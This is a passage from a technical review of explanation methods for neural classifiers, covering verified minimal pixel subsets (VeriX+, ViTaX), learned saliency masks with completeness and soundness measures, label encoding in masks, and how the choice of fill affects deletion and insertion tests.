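VeriX+ uses an ε of 5% on MNIST and 1% on its two collections of colour images. At 1%, a pixel can change by only two or three brightness levels out of 255, so every object in the picture stays visible, including the parts outside the explanation. The proof shows that slight changes to those parts cannot change the class, but not that the network would predict the same class without them. VeriX+ may therefore leave out a pixel that the network relies on, if a 1% change to that pixel would not change the class.

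The small range keeps the altered images close to the original, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem that SIS has when it removes almost everything. It also means that no baseline colour is automatically excluded from the mask. SMUG's fill of zero excludes the black background of MNIST from its minimal masks, whereas VeriX lets a black pixel become slightly brighter, so its masks can include black pixels. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten 2 whose explanation includes background pixels as well as parts of the stroke. They suggest that the prediction depends on some of the background not being white, because white there could make the digit a 0 or a 3.

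The proof doesn't fully support that reading. Wu and colleagues explain the highlighted pixels in another image of a 2 by noting that turning some of them from black to white can make the network predict 8. But ε is 5%, so the verifier doesn't cover a change from black to white. It establishes only that the pixel matters when it and the released pixels change slightly.

An image that the network classifies the same way under every change within ε has an empty explanation. Wu and colleagues leave such images out when they compute average explanation size. This has a large effect in their study of adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images, designed to fool the network, to the training data. With adversarial training, the share of correctly classified digits with an empty explanation rose from 4% to 52.3%, and the average size of the remaining explanations fell from 177 to 128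 pixels.

They suggest that the adversarially trained network has learned which pixels hold the key information and can rely on fewer of them. A simpler explanation, which follows from the definition, is that the procedure can release more pixels when a network resists small changes, whether or not the network uses fewer pixels.

A large explanation is still a useful warning that an input may be misclassified or may not be a digit at all. The ordinary network's explanations averaged 399 pixels for misclassified digits and 177 for correct ones. Another MNIST network received traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, cropped and turned grey. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time, and for traffic signs the figure was 98%. Explanation size distinguished these images from digits better than the network's confidence did. Both results make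 sense if size measures how easily small changes can alter the prediction.

### Sizes, times and networks in VeriX+

For the main experiments, the researchers used the first 100 test images from each of three collections, excluding those with empty explanations. From GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, they used the ten most frequent classes. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and images in the other two collections have 1,024. The table compares VeriX with the version of VeriX+ that uses the new order and a binary search, which tests blocks of pixels together before splitting them.

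| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX+, pixels | Share of image in VeriX+ | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 23% | 92 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 13% | 439 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 33% | 615 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 35% | 1,898 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 45% | 438 | 239 |
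| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 54% | 1,617 | 371 |

The explanations are smaller because of the new order. For a given order, the binary search finds the same explanation in less time. Another option, QuickXplain, adjusts the order as it runs, but with the new order it removed less than one extra pixel on average and took longer.

These networks are very small. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes fully connected networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and convolutional networks with two small convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 neurons. Accuracy was 93.8% and 96.3% on MNIST, and 85.9% and 90.3% on the traffic signs.

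VeriX+ also handled two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and its explanations averaged 15 tokens and took 37 seconds. The researchers used only reviews longer than 500 tokens and dropped every case whose explanation had 50 tokens or more, so the average is weak evidence of how short explanations usually are.

For text, ε limits how far an embedding can move. The proof for one review fixes "intelligent" and "movies" and lets the embeddings of the other words move by up to 0.05. A move that small may not reach any other word's embedding, in which case the proof covers no change of wording. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method that allows replacing each word with any of its closest neighbours in the vocabulary. Such a proof is easier to interpret because it covers actual substitutions.

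Comparisons with heuristic methods give contradictory results on explanation size. Wu and colleagues report that VeriX+ explanations are much smaller than those from LIME and from Anchors, which looks for features that almost always preserve the prediction when the others change at random. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, found the reverse for the original VeriX, which kept 472 features on average on MNIST, compared with 44 for LIME and 42 for Anchors. It also took 700 seconds instead of about four.

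The second comparison used versions of LIME and Anchors adapted to stop once the prediction is likely to hold. A guarantee against every change in a range is stricter than a high probability under random changes, so it predictably takes more pixels. Neither comparison shows which method describes the network more accurately.

### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

VeriX guards against a change to any other class. Wang and colleagues argue that some mistakes matter far more than others. For example, reading a stop sign as "no passing" is less dangerous than reading it as "60 kph". In their method, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score, then uses a verifier to find the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can vary by ε without the dangerous class scoring higher than the correct one.

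ViTaX's guarantee covers changes to the highlighted pixels while the rest stay fixed, whereas VeriX fixes the highlighted pixels and varies the rest. In the two-feature model with ε = 1, suppose that both methods consider x1 first. Both find that x1 can vary safely, so VeriX leaves it out and returns {x2}, while ViTaX returns {x1}.

A ViTaX mask is therefore not a sufficient subset in any of the three senses. It can guarantee that slightly changing the most sensitive pixels will not make the classifier label this stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the guarantee does not cover changes to other pixels.

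On traffic signs, ViTaX highlighted 31 features in 47 seconds, while VeriX kept 765 and took 1,536 seconds. The two sizes are not directly comparable, because more pixels can vary safely in a more robust network, which makes VeriX's set smaller and ViTaX's larger. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count ViTaX's smaller size as an advantage.

They also held each method's highlighted features fixed and replaced the rest with features from images of the dangerous class. The classifier predicted a class other than the dangerous one in 93% of trials for VeriX and 70% for ViTaX. This fits the direction of the guarantees, but VeriX also kept about 25 times as many features, which left fewer to replace. ViTaX did better on a fidelity metric that measures how much changing the highlighted features raises the dangerous class's score. This metric favours ViTaX because ViTaX chooses features by their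 effect on that class's score.

### How far the proofs scale

A verifier calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the bound is above zero, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron that could be either active or zero and checks the two cases separately, splitting them again if necessary. Each neuron split this way can double the number of cases, and explaining one image takes hundreds of these proofs.

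On large networks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without an answer. When this happens, VeriX+ keeps the pixel in the explanation. The prediction is still guaranteed, but the explanation may not be minimal, since a longer run might have shown that the pixel was unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues tested this on networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, with a limit of 60 seconds per question. Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexample for any pixel it kept. They then separated the kept pixels into those with a counterexample and those still undecided, and let the undecided pixels vary in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives averages over three images from each collection.

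| Collection and definition | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0 | 452 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, revised | 207 | 249 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0 | 731 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, revised | 467 | 266 | 1.8 |

The revised explanations still keep 58% of the pixels in the MNIST images and 72% in the CIFAR-10 images. They are more informative because they show which pixels the verifier could not decide, but the pixels with counterexamples are not necessarily essential. In a nine-feature example from the same paper, the standard procedure yields a proof that feature 8 can vary without changing the prediction. The revised procedure also lets the undecided feature 7 vary, so the verifier finds a counterexample and feature 8 is placed in the group described as more important.

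FaVeX, the algorithm behind these results, saves time by reusing the case splits from earlier checks and by starting each search for a counterexample from the previous near miss. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, it took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 for a binary search. The two large networks were trained to be easier to verify, so networks of the same size trained normally may be harder.

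FAME saves time by using its linear limits instead of case splits. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, it kept 322 pixels and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for VeriX+. A final VeriX+ run on FAME's result removed no more pixels and brought the total to 138 seconds, so most of the time went into proving that the set was minimal. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, however, the combined method kept more pixels than VeriX+ alone (333 compared with 313).

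Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a residual network for CIFAR-10, which is deeper and has connections that skip layers. However, Wu and colleagues say that their own method does not yet scale to large language models.

### Training a network to supply its own subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid the search by training the network to output a sufficient subset along with its prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network gives each feature a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a mask. During training, the masked input goes back through the same network, and the objective rewards a correct prediction on the full input, the same prediction on the masked input, and a small mask.

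The user can choose any of the three meanings of "sufficient" for the masked input. Training can replace the removed features with a fixed baseline, draw their values at random, or search within a range for values that change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues tested the approach on images and text. They report that it finds small, faithful subsets of features with much less computation than methods that explain an already trained network, and that it predicts about as well as standard training.

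The network is trained on masked inputs, so they are closer to its training data than they would be for an ordinary classifier. But the method cannot explain an existing network without retraining it, and the retrained network may use different evidence. It could also learn to encode its prediction in the positions of the pixels it keeps. Rong and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 masks showed that positions alone can reveal the class. In that case, the kept pixels can preserve the prediction without showing what in the original image led to it.

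The training objective encourages sufficiency but does not guarantee it for a new image. Running the network once more with the masked pixels set to a fixed baseline shows whether the prediction holds for that baseline. If the masked pixels can take a range of values, a search may miss a counterexample, and only a verifier can prove that none exists.

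## Learned image masks that must also fail for wrong labels

Greedy searches, logical solvers and verifiers treat each pixel as either kept or removed. A learned mask instead gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, because gradient descent works by changing values in small steps. A pixel with a mask value of 0.3 becomes a blend of 30% of its own colour and 70% of the fill. The optimiser calculates how a slight change to each mask value would affect the classifier's score, then adjusts all the values together.

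Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two goals for the search. The preservation game looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score of a class high, and the deletion game for the smallest part whose removal makes the score collapse. If m is the mask and f_c(m) is the score of class c on the masked image, the optimiser minimises one of these:

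- **Preservation:** λ × (sum of m) − f_c(m)
- **Deletion:** λ × (sum of 1 − m) + f_c(m)

The number λ sets the price of each pixel kept or deleted.

In the two-feature model min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with a fill of 0 and λ below 1, every mask whose values sum to 1 solves the preservation game. The masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) match the two smallest sufficient subsets. But an optimiser that starts with equal values converges to (1/2, 1/2), which looks like the credits from integrated gradients.

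### Evidence in the shape of the mask

The optimiser can adjust thousands of mask values, and it will make any change that moves the score. Fong and Vedaldi found that it often produced artefacts, which are patterns that come from the mask instead of the photograph. In one deletion game, the mask introduced sharp shapes into the sky and left the pole in the picture untouched. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. The network no longer recognised either picture correctly.

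They made artefacts harder to form in three ways. They shifted the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, so the result could not depend on exact alignment. They learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold. They also added a smoothness penalty, called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid block of 10 by 10 kept pixels has 40 places where a kept pixel meets a removed one, while 100 scattered pixels have 400, so the penalty favours the block.

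Dabkowski and Gal combined the deletion and preservation games in one objective, with penalties for mask size and roughness, and trained a second network to produce the mask in a single pass. They filled the masked area at random with either a blurred copy of the image or a noisy solid colour, so that the masking network could not adapt to either. At first, this network masked the dominant object whatever class they named. Their fix, an early example of training with wrong labels, was to name a fake class in 30% of the training steps and apply only the size penalty in those steps, which taught the network to return an empty mask.

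### Completeness and soundness

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) searched for masks that supported labels the network had rejected. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. The mask for "bird" scored about 0.90, averaged over different mask sizes. The mask for "frog" scored about 0.71, even with a smoothness penalty. If a method can produce a mask that supports "frog" almost as well as another supports "bird", its mask for "bird" is weak evidence of what the network used.

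They therefore require a method to produce a map for every label. Let f(x, a) be the network's probability for label a on the full image x. To get the map's score g(x, a), they keep the s highest-ranked pixels, make the rest grey and record the probability of a, then average the results over all values of s. They define:

- **Completeness:** α(x, a) = min(1, max(g(x, a), ε₁) / f(x, a))
- **Soundness:** β(x, a) = min(1, max(f(x, a), ε₂) / g(x, a))

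Completeness is low when the network gives a label a high probability on the full image but the label's map does not preserve it. Soundness is low when a map makes a label more probable than it was on the full image. The thresholds, 0.01 for ε₁ and 0.001 for ε₂ in the main experiments, limit the influence of tiny probabilities. For each image, the researchers take the lowest value of each measure over the labels, then average over images. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the credits.

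The terms "completeness" and "soundness" come from logic, where a proof system is complete if every true statement has a proof and sound if no false statement has one. Here the statement is "the network gives x the label a", the map is the proof, and f(x, a) measures how true the statement is. But soundness in logic rules out every proof of a false statement, whereas β depends only on the one map that the method returns. A method can therefore look sound because it doesn't search for convincing maps for wrong labels.

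The following scores are invented to show how a method can be complete and unsound.

| Label | Network, full image | Method A's map | Method B's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| truck | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| cat | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

Method A has a completeness of 1, because each of its maps scores at least as high as the full image. Its map for "cat" gives it a soundness of only 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. Method B has a completeness of 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 and a soundness of 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. Someone who looked only at the maps for "ship" would prefer method A.

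### A random photograph as the fill

Gupta and colleagues also designed a mask method with these two requirements in mind. It fills the removed pixels from a randomly chosen training image, so the kept pixels have to win against whatever that image shows. For an image x, a label a and a random image r, it minimises

average over r of [−log f(m × x + (1 − m) × r, a)] + λ₁ × (sum of m) + λ₂ × (total variation of m).

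On larger images, the method learns a coarse mask and enlarges it fourfold. Earlier work made masks smooth and coarse so that they would look natural, but Gupta and colleagues justify both choices by their effect on soundness.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which adds up the contributions of the features and predicts the positive label if the total is above zero. Suppose that six features in a row contribute 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1, for a total of 6. A mask that can keep any three features can keep the three negative ones, which total −3 and support the wrong label. If the mask must keep three neighbouring features, their total is always at least 1, so it can support only the right label. They prove a general version for features in random order, where an interval of suitable length will probably support the predicted label and not the other one.

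The negative contributions in this example are real evidence that the classifier uses, since removed features contribute zero and the mask's shape has no effect. The mask for the wrong label fails because it selects only one side of the evidence. Soundness therefore penalises one-sided selection as well as artefacts. The proof also relies on the random order, which spreads the contrary evidence evenly. In a photograph, the evidence for a second class may form one compact object that a smooth mask can easily isolate.

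### Results on Imagenette

The main comparison used a ResNet50 classifier and 1,000 test images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The comparison methods included iGOS++, which uses integrated gradients to guide the search for a mask; a masking network by Phang and colleagues; and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Higher scores are better.

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
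|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard version | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, learned at full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same, with a tenth of the smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same, learned with a grey fill | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
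| Spot at the centre of every image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Making the masks finer or coarser hardly changed completeness but greatly reduced soundness. Learning the masks with random images also worked better than learning them with grey, even though the test used grey. The spot at the centre, which depends on neither the photograph nor the network, did at least as well as iGOS++ on both measures, so good scores on them do not show that a map depends on what the network has learned. Gupta and colleagues attribute the spot's good results on other tests to objects usually being in the middle of the picture.

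Removing smoothing altogether had a larger effect. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and only the network's top two labels, masks with neither the penalty nor the coarse grid had a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 0.19. With both, completeness was 0.71 and soundness was 0.75. Gupta and colleagues describe the drop in completeness as slight, which fits the Imagenette results better than these.

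Smoothing had much less effect on CIFAR-10 in the test that checked all ten labels. Without a penalty, soundness was 0.10, the lowest value the test's thresholds allowed, so almost every image had a highly convincing mask for some wrong label. The strongest penalty raised soundness only to 0.19 and lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80.

Phang and colleagues' masks are sound because their network computes a mask for the top label and returns it for every label, so it never computes one to support a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating". When they did the same with their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. The thresholds allow this because any map counts as complete for a label with a probability below 0.01. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a measure of effort, the lowest completeness among wrong labels with a probability of at least 0.01.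 Both versions of their masks did badly on it.

### A weak second object

A convincing mask for a wrong label can pick out an object that is really in the image. In one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the mask for "desktop computer" scored 0.29, for a soundness of 0.44. With ten times the penalty, it scored 0.15, for a soundness of 0.89. Gupta and colleagues present the higher soundness as a benefit of smoothing, but the mask that scored 0.29 might have isolated a computer from the desk around it.

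The network's probabilities add up to 1, so hiding one object raises the probability of another. Suppose the evidence in a photograph has a weight of 90 for "elephant", 9 for "zebra" and 1 for everything else. The probability of "zebra" is then 9%. A mask that hides only the elephant raises it to 90%, although the evidence for the zebra has not changed. If the map's average over all mask sizes is 0.45, its soundness is 0.09/0.45 = 0.2, even though the map points to a real zebra.

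Gupta and colleagues show photographs containing both animals and count it as an advantage that their method finds a separate mask for each. They limit their definitions to images with a single label and leave multiple labels for later work. This restriction matters in practice because a photograph with one official label can still contain other recognisable objects.

Soundness can also miss artefacts in the mask for the right label. If the network is 99% confident in "ship", a map for "ship" has a soundness of at least 0.99 whatever it contains, since its score can't exceed 1. The scores for other labels show whether the method tends to create evidence that isn't in the image, but they don't show that any particular mask is free of artefacts. A more direct check would apply the same mask to unrelated photographs. If the label's score stayed high, the evidence would be coming from the mask's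 shape.

### Labels written into the choice of pixels

Gupta and colleagues explain a fixed network, so their masks can only exploit responses that the network already has. When researchers train a classifier on the masked images, it can also learn to infer the label from which pixels the mask keeps. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. L2X reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits when it could select only one pixel per image. The selecting network had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded the label in the pixel's position.

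Masks can also encode the label through irrelevant objects. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes an experiment on images that each contained a digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The learned masks selected rectangles and often avoided the digit, yet the classifier was about 99% accurate. When the researchers uncovered extra areas at random, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Uncovering random areas during training kept average accuracy above 93% and made the encoding less useful.

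*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes the label if the method's choice of which features to keep gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give.

They illustrate it with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with 90% probability, and if c = 0, it equals b with the same probability. A method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. If a = 1 and nothing else is known, the label is 1 with 70% probability. If the method has chosen to show a, the probability is 90%, because the choice reveals that c = 1, but nothing shown to the reader indicates that c mattered.

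Common tests can reward explanations that encode the label in their choice of features. ROAR, which removes the selected features and trains a new classifier on the rest, gives the coin-flip method the best possible score because the remaining features contain no information about the label. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains its judging network on randomly chosen features so that their positions contain no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that explanations with the best possible EVAL-X score do not encode, but that an encoding explanation can still score higher than a non-encoding one when each may show only one feature. They propose STRIPE-X, which adds a penalty for encoding and ranks non-encoding explanations first. It also detected encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

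Another approach is to hide the mask's outline. Rong and colleagues showed that a small network could identify almost every removed pixel when they all had the same fill colour. They instead replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which made the removed pixels much harder to identify.

### An opponent who chooses misleading features

Soundness is a stronger requirement when someone tries to deceive the classifier. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier called Arthur that sees only selected features. Merlin selects features to help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects features to mislead him. Arthur does not know who sent the features and may answer "Don't know!" Completeness is the probability that Arthur is right with Merlin's features, and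 soundness is the probability that Morgana does not fool him.

Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and islands. Merlin could agree with Arthur to send the sea from every picture of a boat and the sky from every picture of an island. Morgana can then send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Once Arthur stops trusting sea and sky, Merlin has to send features that occur only with the right class.

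Wäldchen and colleagues prove that when both scores are high, the selected features must reveal at least a certain amount about the class, but this lower limit also depends on how features are distributed in the data. In one constructed dataset, the first class has six pictures with one fish each and a seventh with six pieces of fruit. The second class has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and a seventh with six fish. Accepting any fish as proof of the first class and any fruit as proof of the second fails on only one picture in seven, yet each individual fish appears once in each class and so reveals nothing about the class on its own.

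The guarantee applies to a classifier trained for this game, not to an ordinary network explained after training. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the same game with recognisable concepts in place of pixels, which makes the selected evidence easier to read.

### Matching the score instead of maximising it

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEAMS, a method for ordinary image networks that changes the optimisation objective. SEAMS minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs on the masked and original images, so it would penalise a mask that raised a label's probability from 0.13 to 0.29, as well as one that lowered it. For a label with a probability near zero, however, an almost empty mask may be enough, so this objective does not force the method to look for false evidence either.

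The fill blends a heavily distorted copy of the photograph with a blurred one. The distorted copy discourages masks that rely on leftover colours and textures, and the blurred copy avoids the sharp edges that produce artefacts. As the mask gets smaller, the blurred copy makes up more of the fill, so the removed areas still show the broad layout of the scene. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their masks as sufficient only together with this fill.

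SEAMS also tests its masks with the neighbour-average fill from Rong and colleagues, which it does not use in its search. On one vision transformer, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave the class an average probability of 74% with SEAMS, 43% with iGOS++ and 24% with Extremal Perturbations, an older method that learns masks of a fixed size. This is good evidence that the selected pixels do not depend entirely on the original fill, but the test measures only whether the pixels support the network's own answer.

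SEAMS masks were fairly stable across repeated searches on the same network, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. The stability across repeated searches rules out random variation in the search as the cause of the low correlations, but the networks may also respond differently to the blurred and distorted fill.

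## Deletion and insertion tests under eleven fills

Researchers usually score a saliency map by removing pixels and recording how the classifier responds. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) named the two standard versions of this test deletion and insertion. Both need a fill for the missing pixels, and the choice of fill can determine which explanation method scores best.

### Drawing the two curves

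A deletion test starts from the original image:

1. Sort the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Record the classifier's score for the predicted class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked remaining pixel with the fill and record the score again. On large images, each step replaces a batch of pixels.
4. Repeat the third step until only fill is left.
5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

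In a deletion test, a small area under the score curve is good because it means the score fell early. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose an image has four pixels, p1 to p4, each with a brightness of 1. The classifier's score is min(1, p1 + p2), so p3 and p4 don't affect it. The fill is black (0). The area under a curve between two neighbouring points is their average height times the step width, which is 1/4 here.

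| Ranking | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, p3, p4 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| p1, p3, p2, p4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| p3, p4, p1, p2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

The last ranking does worst in both tests. Only deletion separates the other two, because the score doesn't fall until both p1 and p2 are deleted, whereas inserting either one restores it. With a grey fill of 0.5, two grey pixels add up to 1, so the score never changes and every ranking has an area of 1 in both tests.

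Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. A classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, for example. For the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. The later *FRInGe* uses a blurred fill for both tests, so deletion scores from different papers can measure different things.

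Deletion and insertion scores are also used for training. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on smooth versions of them, so any preference that comes from the fill can end up in the explanations.

### Rankings on two image networks

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of fill affects the results of deletion and insertion tests. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with over 2,000 photographs for the deletion test, and repeated both tests with eleven fills.

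| Type of fill | Fills |
|---|---|
| One value | zero, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, the dataset's median colour |
| Noise | uniform, normal |
| Taken from the image | its average colour, its pixels shuffled across the whole image, its pixels shuffled within a small area |
| Frequencies | scrambled magnitudes, scrambled phases |

The last two fills treat an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall.

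On the same network, the methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. Picard and colleagues point out that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. They found the same instability in a vision transformer tested with nine fills.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability has a drawback. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which the images were still close to the training data.

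They attribute the stability to the starting image of the insertion test, which is unlike anything in the training data whatever the fill. The methods that score best are those that make the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. A ranking can therefore be stable because the test consistently measures this ability, which is not the same as faithfulness.

Part of the contrast arises because a deletion curve is highest at the start, when the image is nearly intact, so much of its area comes from there. The 80% figure also describes where the area builds up, but a ranking depends on where the methods' curves differ. If the curves differ mainly at the end of the deletion test, when most of the image is fill, the ranking could still depend on unusual images.

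*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion because it begins near the original image. It also found that sharp maps did better on deletion and spread-out maps did better on insertion, which helps explain why the spread-out maps from *RISE* did well on insertion.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score still leaves the ranking of methods dependent on the fill. Blücher and colleagues, who proposed this measure as symmetric relevance gain, found fairly consistent rankings with it, but Picard and colleagues did not when they tested it on twelve methods with ten fills. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's fills, none of which removed much information.

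### The same conflict in a linear model

The instability can occur even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Picard and colleagues also studied this case, defining the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after each removal, so a lower score is better.

With a fill of zero, removing feature i lowers the output by its weight times its value, wi × xi. The best ranking therefore puts the feature with the largest product first. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives this ranking. So do Gradient × Input, single-feature removal and *RISE*, which averages the outputs for many random masks.

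Their other fill adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the feature. This number averages 1/2, so "removing" feature i changes the output by wi/2 on average. The best ranking now depends only on the weights, not on the features' own values.

The table works this out for a model with weights of 3 and 1. Both inputs have an output of 7 before any removal.

| Input | Fill | Outputs if feature 1 goes first | Sum | Outputs if feature 2 goes first | Sum |
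|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | zero | 1, 0 | **1** | 6, 0 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | added noise | 8.5, 9 | 17.5 | 7.5, 9 | **16.5** |
| (1, 4) | zero | 4, 0 | 4 | 3, 0 | **3** |
| (1, 4) | added noise | 8.5, 9 | 17.5 | 7.5, 9 | **16.5** |

The best order depends on the input with the zero fill, but is the same for both inputs with the added-noise fill. For (2, 1), the two fills give opposite best orders.

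The table also shows a sign error in the paper's appendix. Picard and colleagues state that removing the largest weight first gives the lowest deletion score under added noise, so the plain gradient, which equals the weights, is optimal. But the noise is positive on average, so it raises the output most where the weight is largest. Removing the smallest weight first therefore gives the lowest score, and the plain gradient gives the highest. Their statement would be correct if the noise were subtracted. If the noise averaged zero, it would not change the expected output, and every order would have the same expected score. The correction does not affect their main point that two fills can require different rankings for the same model.

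In all these cases, if a fill replaces feature i with a value that averages ci, the best order is by wi × (xi − ci). In a linear model, this is exactly the attribution that integrated gradients gives feature i with baseline c. Integrated gradients therefore scores best on the deletion test when its baseline matches the test's fill. Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this in a real network, where a blurred baseline did well when they also removed pixels by blurring.

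The proof doesn't apply to the noise fills in the ResNet50 experiment, because they replace a pixel's value instead of adding to it. For uniform noise between 0 and 1, the average replacement is 1/2, so by the rule, the best ranking in a linear model comes from integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline.

### What a fill should do

Picard and colleagues required that a fill remove the information in the pixels it replaces and keep the altered image close to the network's training images. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill covered more of the image, and closeness with the same nearest-image comparison as before.

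Existing fills that removed more information also produced more unusual images, and none did well on both criteria. A patch that looks blank to a person may still resemble an object to a network. An image made entirely of fill should get about the same score for every class, but a ResNet50 assigned high confidence to a single class for most of the fills tested.

Filling the missing region with a generative model gives natural-looking images but can still make the deletion test fail, as Picard and colleagues show with a husky in the snow. Suppose a classifier relies on the snow and a faithful map ranks the snow highest. The test removes the snow, and the generator uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with more snow. The score stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad result. Removing the dog can make the problem worse, since the generator may replace it with snow too and add to the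 evidence the classifier relies on.

The other example compares a scattered mask with a more structured one. The generator restored much the same image from both, so the two rankings received identical deletion scores. In such cases the test measures what the generator can reconstruct from the rest of the image.

Picard and colleagues therefore propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the image. They start with Fourier magnitudes averaged over natural images and adjust only the phases, until the activations in the network's last hidden layer are as close to zero as possible. If those activations were exactly zero, the class scores would depend only on the final layer's biases. The fills for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports their view that no single image is empty for every network.

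This fill gave a better trade-off than the other ten or so, but the comparison partly favoured it because the final layer computes the class scores from the activations that the fill suppresses, so low scores are expected. The researchers also acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. Its target of zero activations applies only to an image made entirely of fill. Halfway through a deletion test, the image is part photograph and part synthetic pattern, with new edges between them, and the activations can be far from zero.

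A better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct. Showing this would require a case where the right explanation is known independently.

### Retraining after removal

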